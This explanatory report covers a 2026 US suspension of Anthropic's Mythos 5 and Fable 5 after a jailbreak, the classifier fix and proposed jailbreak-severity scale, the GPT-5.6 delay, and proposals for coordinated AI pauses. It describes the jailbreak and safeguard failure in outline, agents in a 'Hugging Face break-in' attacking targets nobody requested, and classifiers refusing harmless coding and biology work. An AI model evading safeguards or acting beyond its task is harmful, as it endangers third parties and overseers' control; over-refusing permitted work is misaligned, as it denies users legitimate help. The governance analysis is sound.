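Lutnick based the order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule about technology that might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Specialists in export law told Reuters they doubted that these powers applied. AI companies mostly keep their models on their own servers and let customers use them remotely, and the export regulations do not control remote access. Reddie described the same problem, that the model's weights never leave the United States and only access to its abilities crosses the border. The question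 was still unresolved when the department withdrew the order.

The order would stay in force until the department sent another letter revising or rescinding it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. In the meantime, Anthropic could apply for individual licences.

### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff spoke with officials almost every day. On 15 June they met at the Commerce Department, where Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined them. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, later met Lutnick. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei had stayed in the background and that this had reduced friction.

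On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Four days later four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions to answer by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models with the same abilities remained unrestricted, what criteria he would use to rescind the order and who would make that decision.

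By then, officials had given several different conditions for lifting the order. Sacks said that Fable 5 could return to sale once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic had control over only the first of these conditions. Negotiators were told, more vaguely, that the restrictions would end when the government's security concerns had been addressed.

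On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order by allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list named more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original order.

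The version with fewer safeguards returned before the version with more. This makes sense if the danger depends mainly on the user. The government could vet a hundred institutions, but anyone with an account could use Fable 5, and only its safeguards kept those users from the model's hacking abilities. The two decisions were four days apart, and neither side has said that experience with the vetted institutions influenced the decision on Fable 5.

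Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In export control, diversion means technology reaching someone it was not meant for. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft followed.

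Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to anyone, but it still coordinated with the government over which Glasswing members to readmit. On 9 July, nine days after the legal restriction ended, Quartz (2026) described the model as still limited to a narrow set of American organisations.

### What Anthropic changed

The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to detect and block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model, Fable 5, which had the same abilities on 1 July as on 9 June but a stricter filter.

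Anthropic says that the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The figure comes from the company's own tests of that one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the safeguards would work against others. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, though repeated attempts would also give the company's monitoring more chances to notice. Anthropic adds that in the rare cases where the model does answer, the information may be too general to help an attacker.

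Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government needed to suspend the model over them.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. It said it would report significant jailbreaks quickly, share the fixes so that officials could test them, and provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

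Lutnick made the release conditional on Anthropic's commitment to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, according to DW. Because they extend to future models, these commitments are broader than the classifier, which addressed a complaint about one model. Lutnick could restore the licence requirement if the company broke the commitments or if circumstances changed, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

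### More blocked requests

The classifier blocks more harmless work, as Anthropic said when it announced the return. The company warned that some routine coding and debugging tasks would go to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

Anthropic's classifiers sometimes misjudge whether a request is dangerous, so the company sets them to also block requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of extra blocked requests a safety margin. A wider margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request will get through, but it gives ordinary users more refusals. Fable 5 launched with a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and users were complaining about it before the suspension.

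Within days of the return, some users reported that Fable 5 had got worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* described complaints that the model restricted more coding tasks and refused basic biology questions. The coding complaints match Anthropic's warning. The new classifier does not obviously explain the biology complaints, because Anthropic built it for cybersecurity and Fable 5 had blocked some biology questions from the start. No one has published a count of harmless requests blocked before and after the return, so the size of any increase is unknown. Anthropic promised to reduce mistaken blocks over the following weeks.

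Users also objected to the price. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only a week, capped at half of a subscriber's usage allowance, and then charge for it separately. It later extended the period to 12 July. This was a commercial decision with no stated connection to the government's concerns.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued from the start that the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that the weaknesses found with it were minor and already known. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every developer would stop all new frontier releases.

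Anthropic later tested its claim on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the weaknesses that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not prevent anyone from obtaining that information. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, received the report from Anthropic and read it. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents.

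Officials described a much more serious failure, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The two accounts cannot both describe the same finding. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without its report.

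Even if Amazon's researchers obtained only ordinary results, their jailbreak supports part of the government's case because it shows that a safeguard can fail. Fable 5's safeguards restricted access to a model that Anthropic considered better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled people. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached that level. On this argument, the comparison with Haiku 4.5 is irrelevant, because a failed safeguard on Haiku exposes only Haiku's abilities. Anthropic replies that the technique reached no further than the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Whether that is true depends on how thoroughly the company explored variations of the technique, which it has not described.

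Anthropic's own warnings also counted against it. In April it had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people thought the company had brought its troubles on itself.

Foreign spying was the other stated reason. Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. It gave no evidence of this risk, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Albergotti could not learn which group it was or how it had gained access. Anthropic said officials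 had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

The order suited neither concern very well. American criminals could use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals could, so a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy for a weak safeguard. Spying was a better reason to restrict foreigners, but then a classifier that blocks one technique was an odd reason to let them back. Officials most likely wanted the model off the market quickly and used export control because they already had that power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab similarly said that the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

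### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about severity, which the two sides had no agreed way to measure. In response, Anthropic proposed a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
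| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on both breadth and capability gain if Anthropic is right that it was narrow and that weaker models produced the same results. It would score high on both if the officials are right. The scale would not have ended the disagreement in June, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test whether Fable 5 did anything that Haiku 4.5 could not, and how many other kinds of attack the technique unlocked.

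Anthropic has not explained how the four scores combine or what total would justify withdrawing a model. It has described its response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. In those cases, it would begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

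The capability score compares a jailbroken model with the tools widely available at the time. Because those tools keep improving, the same jailbreak could score high in June and low in December without anyone having fixed it. This is reasonable for a company deciding which flaw to fix first, but a regulator might object that it allows the accepted level of danger to rise with each new release. The scale also only ranks flaws and contains no test for when a suspended model may return.

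### The missing reasons for the return

On 30 June Fox Business could not determine which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to withdraw the controls. Three days earlier, Wingrove and Metz had tried and failed to find out what Anthropic had done to get Mythos 5 partly cleared.

Several explanations for why officials allowed the models back fit the known facts. The new classifier may have been enough, as Anthropic's account implies. Officials may have cared more about the commitments on future models. Or they may have finished hardening their own systems, which one official had called the condition for release. Lutnick's announcement mentioned diversion risks, and his letter mentioned Anthropic's commitments, but he published neither the evaluation he cited nor a standard that the models had met. Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards.

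Other developers therefore cannot tell what would lead the government to suspend one of their models, or what they would have to do to have the suspension lifted. The members of Congress had asked Lutnick for this information. Anthropic wrote afterwards that developers and governments need an agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

### The request to delay GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to release the model only to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was starting with a limited preview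 at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The GPT-5.6 case was a delay rather than a suspension, because no customer lost anything they already had. About 20 partners took part in the preview. OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers, and officials commented on them. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

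OpenAI called its participation voluntary. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models and ruled out compulsory licensing. Two days before the public release, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had approved it. A White House official replied that companies need no such permission and that decisions on release "rest entirely with the companies".

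That is correct as a description of the executive order but less convincing as a description of OpenAI's position in June. The government had just forced Anthropic's best models off the market after Anthropic declined a request to withdraw one voluntarily. Someone familiar with that episode told Axios that companies would no longer risk crossing the White House. But OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the order against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot be the whole explanation.

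The officials were concerned that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI had judged that Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because it was uncertain how people might combine it with other tools.

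Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talking with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He said reviewers had raised concerns and OpenAI had resolved them, but the reports do not list the changes. It is unclear whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer or mainly satisfied officials that OpenAI's existing safeguards worked.

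### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

An earlier suspension shows how a government can state its conditions in public. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Because the order applied to a territory, OpenAI could keep the service running elsewhere. Anthropic could not do this with an order based on nationality.

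On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to have the order suspended. The company had to explain publicly how it used personal data, and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to let people object to that use, even if they had never used ChatGPT, and ask returning Italian users to confirm their age. Other demands had later deadlines, including 15 May for running a public information campaign and 30 September for putting a proper age-verification system in place.

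ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI added notices, forms and an age check but, as with Fable 5, did not have to train a new model. Unlike in the Fable 5 case, anyone could compare the changes with a published list. The Garante set a later deadline for the slower work, so the service did not have to stay offline until OpenAI had finished everything.

The Garante continued its investigation after the service was back. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for breaching data-protection law, and OpenAI appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

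That ruling came almost three years after the suspension and concerned the fine, not the temporary order, which had long since ended. The published conditions let people check whether OpenAI had complied, but they did not protect the regulator's later decision from being overturned. The appeal could not have helped OpenAI in April 2023. When a suspension lasts a few weeks and a court case takes years, a company has good reason to meet a regulator's demands even if it thinks they are unlawful.

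## Proposals for a pause that binds every developer

A company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and its rivals can still build the system it was worried about. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, complained about this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

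A company can instead promise to slow down if everyone else does, but that promise may never take effect. Anthropic made one in June, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed it, arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. Scientific American quoted a sceptic who thought that, even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk did endorse Amodei's call for pacing in September, though an endorsement does not oblige him to slow down.

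A pause that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone, if each developer could see that the others had stopped. Researchers and company leaders have proposed defining such a pause by test results, waiting times, a score for the model, computing power or chips. The choice among these determines what inspectors would have to check and what a developer would have to hide in order to cheat.

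### Coordinated pausing after a failed test

The idea of a joint pause with a defined trigger goes back to 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed one for frontier developers. That year's open letter had asked for training to stop at once. Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to carry on until a test found a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to design biological weapons.
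2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back its release, along with work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The pause would also affect customers, because developers would have to restrict access to similar models already in use. Developers cannot restrict access to a model once anyone has downloaded its weights, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to publish the weights of frontier models. Developers would also stop publishing related research, to prevent others from quickly building a model with the same abilities. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that the research itself should stop.

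They leave open what counts as failing a test and which models are "similar", both of which are difficult to define. They want pauses to be rare because pauses are so disruptive, but a very high threshold for failure would let some dangerous models through. Similarity could depend on the models' design, size, training data or computing power. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Anthropic and Google would have had to decide quickly whether any of their models resembled an unreleased OpenAI model that they knew little about.

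Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. In the weakest version, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator can fine companies that disobey.

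A developer can most easily evade the scheme by not looking for dangerous capabilities. Finding one stops its own work and everyone else's, so a developer has good reason to run few tests or weak ones. A shared auditor removes much of this temptation by running the tests itself. Alaga and Schuett also suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings.

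In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question did not define "sufficiently dangerous", so the experts who agreed may have had different thresholds in mind.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to this scheme because competitors would be agreeing on when to stop work. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed Amodei's proposals, explains that some kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning a court won't consider their actual effects on the market. For other kinds, a court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

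A court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, since several companies would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. If it did, Holland & Knight thinks no safety argument would be likely to save the pause. The rule of reason might not help much either, because courts applying it consider benefits to competition, and safety is a different kind of benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public.

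Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research is much easier to defend in court, but it isn't a pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which eases antitrust rules for joint research, gives only partial protection.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could avoid some of the antitrust risk by using a third party. Each developer would sign a contract with an auditor and learn of a competitor's failed test from the auditor rather than from the competitor. A court might still treat the identical contracts as a single agreement. A safer solution is for the government to mediate between companies or exempt them from antitrust law. Congress could also order the pause by law, so that companies would not need an agreement with one another.

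### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

The first of Amodei's two essays on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

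He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and he believes, though not on the basis of a study, that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed starting with evaluators embedded at each company to check that the company kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify compliance. Holland & Knight gives the example that companies might require a model that can break into software at a certain success rate to pass specified alignment tests before its developer goes further.

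In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pace progress at the frontier more generally. For the speed limit, he recommended that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

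During the wait, training could continue and researchers could keep using older models. How much the wait slowed them would depend on how often new models appeared. If a company finished a model every two months, a 60-day wait would keep each one out of capability research until its successor was ready, so the company would always be working with the previous generation. The same wait would matter much less if a new model came only once a year. The rule would therefore have its greatest effect when progress is fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

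METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that is right, even a complete ban on using AI this way would have cut the pace only by about half, and a temporary ban on using the newest model would have done less. A temporary ban could have a larger effect later, if AI systems come to do most of the research.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version, a 14-day wait that it may lengthen. According to Tech Trenches, the rule covers any new model that advances the frontier, but allows work on alignment, security and safety during the wait. The blog objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Even an honest company would find it difficult to distinguish safety work from other work, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

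The AI Futures Project proposes reserving a share of each company's computing power for safety research. Companies would have to publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code, so a company that secretly used the reserved computing power to improve its models would be sharing the improvements with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing a company's most advanced methods for fear of having to reveal them.

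The AI Futures Project also proposes a much longer wait of about nine months. It would cover all AI research and development, ideally with exceptions for safety work, testing and monitoring. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, the reverse of the usual order. Auditors would have to examine each model's activity and decide whether it was helping with AI research. The group considers this feasible with some practice, but no one has tested it across the industry.

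A company could also try to avoid the wait by training in small steps and releasing a series of modest updates, none of which triggered it. *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, an article on the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI, describes the legal wait as applying to a "much more capable" model. This tactic could work if the law did not define that phrase carefully. Measuring each model against the last one that had completed its wait would close the loophole.

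Another way to slow progress is to limit the computing power available for it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for improving their models. A company might get around this limit by buying training data that a customer generated with the company's model, so the group would ban such purchases and any training on customer data. Auditors would check that the customers were real.

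Any of these rules would need a government willing to impose it. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* that President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. The newspaper also predicted a clash between him and the incoming Congress after Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections. Supporters of a law therefore have a better chance of being heard in Congress, but Trump could still veto a bill.

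The other objection to a US law is that it would let China catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would then have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking a safety agreement with it.

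Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a full pause: the threat from authoritarian states, the great benefits AI will bring, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the first reason as an objection to the United States stopping alone, and asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Such a pause would answer the worry about China but would not address his other two reasons.

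### Shared limits on capability

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable models may become, rather than how soon developers may use them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, introduced the idea on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on thresholds that none of them will cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training.

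To measure perplexity, a tester hides each token of a text in turn and records the probability that the model had given to the correct one. Suppose the text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their geometric mean is the square root of 1/2 × 1/8, which is 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. For a text of N tokens, the formula is

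perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. On its main test set, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. He expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

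Developers could use a perplexity score to stop a model before it became too capable. They can measure the loss repeatedly during pretraining and end the run before it reaches the limit, whereas many of a model's abilities become clear only when someone tests the finished model. Perplexity also reflects better training methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, preferred it to a limit on computing power because much of the recent acceleration has come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

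However, perplexity misses most of what happens after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed OpenAI to build nearly everything up to GPT-5.2. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants to use other measurements as well.

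Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so the same score can mean different things. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, and Diario TI notes that outsiders cannot check them. Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same data, with OpenAI's permission. It reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it already used the same tokens as OpenAI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that other companies may need to measure prediction error per byte, a measure that does not depend on how a model splits the text.

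Developers could cheat on a shared test. A developer near the limit would want its model to score badly, and could leave text similar to the test data out of pretraining, then add it at a later stage. An independent tester could make this harder by keeping the test data secret and measuring every version of the model.

The limit is also hard to set. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. No one knows the lowest possible score, because some text is impossible to predict. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in ability as models approach this minimum. Limits would then have to be set closer and closer together.

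Altman and Brockman extended the proposal eight days later. They want "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people, because even an AI with perfectly aligned goals might become impossible to control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the developers' models.

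Perplexity fits this purpose poorly, since its scale has no point that marks human intelligence. The essay also leaves out most of what would make the limits binding. Diario TI notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The plan also raises the antitrust problem particularly directly, because it gives governments no specific role and relies on competitors agreeing on how good their products may become.

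### A treaty that caps training compute

The international agreement that Scher and co-authors drafted in 2025 would bind governments, which would then restrict their own companies. It would limit training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. In the version that *The Closing Window* summarises, states would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips so that only those centres received them. Equipment at each site would check that the chips were not used for prohibited training.

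Each state would let the others verify all of this. If a state did not trust the monitoring equipment, it could ask for full information on what the chips were doing. As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the power was off. That would be convincing, but it would stop customers from using existing models, as the treaty otherwise allows them to do.

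The first objection is that a government could train a model in secret. It might stockpile chips before the treaty began, buy smuggled ones or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Even an honest government could have trouble proving it had hidden nothing. New techniques might also let someone split a large training run among many small sites, each below the size that requires monitoring. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or watching internet traffic for the unusual transfers such a run would cause.

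William Fithian, one of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, replies that to advance beyond today's best models, a cheat would have to divert more than 100,000 chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. He told Nautilus that China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Chips are also expensive, so buyers record them in sales documents and tax returns. A few missing chips would not matter much if inspectors found the great majority.

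This reply is strongest at the beginning of a pause. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. As this requirement falls, developers could eventually train a dangerous model under the cap or on an unmonitored cluster. The table shows how long this would take if the requirement kept falling at a constant rate.

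| Compute needed for a dangerous model when the cap begins | Time until it fits under the cap at 3 times a year | Time at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times the cap | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |

States could respond by lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. At some point, an ordinary computer might be enough. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would weaken the cap, such as work on more efficient training. *The Closing Window* describes some limit of this kind as necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months.

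Research is harder to police than chips, because an idea can fit in a notebook. Inspectors could regularly interview leading researchers about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier today, so others might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. But some researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and interviews would achieve little if AI systems could do the research themselves.

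A company may need 100,000 chips to train a model, but someone who obtains a copy can run it on a few. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small disk. If a state trained a dangerous model and promised to delete it, other states could not be sure that no copy remained. For this reason, supporters of the treaty want it in place before such models exist.

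The post *AI breakout time*, on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument for a low cap. "Breakout time" is how long a developer secretly violating the pause would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. Because better models speed up research, progress may get faster as the developer nears the dangerous level. A higher cap would therefore leave the developer with less progress to make and better models to help make it. No one has measured breakout time for AI, so the argument doesn't show how low the cap should be.

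### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed making a long pause harder to break by changing which chips factories make. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models for about ten years and make inference-only chips instead.

The design relies on a difference between training and inference. To answer a question, a chip passes data through a model whose weights stay the same. To train a model, it must also repeatedly calculate how each weight should change and store the new values. An inference-only chip restricts the operations needed for these updates. Some versions would also build the weights of one approved model into the chip. Wesley Holliday, another of the researchers, told Nautilus that such chips would also prevent recursive self-improvement through training new models, because AI systems, like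 people, would be unable to train models on them.

Companies already make chips that each run a single model, but these are a poor investment while a better model appears every few months. In Mint, three of the researchers argue that a pause would solve this problem, since the approved models would stay in use for years. They do not see the loss of flexibility as a reason to reject such chips. That loss could still cause trouble if someone found a serious fault in a model after factories had built its weights into millions of chips. Operators could add outside filters, but they could not retrain the model on the chip.

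Governments could enforce a pause largely by controlling a handful of suppliers, because so few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing them, and only the German firm Zeiss supplies the mirrors for those machines. China has tried to build its own supply chain but still needs parts from abroad.

Existing chips are a more immediate problem. States would have to find and register most of them, then monitor them until inference-only chips could take over. Until then, the hardwired pause would depend on the same kind of inspections as the treaty, and Fithian admits that some of the verification tools are still in development. Once the old chips left service, anyone who wanted to restart the race would first have to build new ones. The plan could allow exceptions for scientific research at internationally governed sites, which would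 have to declare what they were doing.

More efficient training threatens this plan too. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell by only a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. A training run that needs 100,000 of today's chips would then need about two. But this calculation assumes that progress would continue at its past rate without the large experiments that helped produce it. Research would almost certainly slow once training chips became scarce, though no one knows by how much. The researchers say that how long the pause could last depends partly on these gains, so the ten years are best understood as a goal.

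### Agreement between Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any willingness to stop frontier training. Holliday thinks changing that may be the hardest part of the plan, but says more cyberattacks could quickly change what politicians consider reasonable. The United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining. The researchers' full plan assumes that both countries come to want a pause, as long as each can verify that the other is pausing.

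Some Chinese observers doubt the motives of the American companies that call for restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering only days before its June appeal. American critics raised the same suspicion. A joint halt would favour the companies that were ahead when it began, because nobody could train a better model to overtake them. Supporters of the hardwired pause accept that those companies could become privileged monopolists and want regulation to stop them from exploiting that position. A halt would preserve the American lead over China, but China has so much less hardware that it might fall further behind without one.

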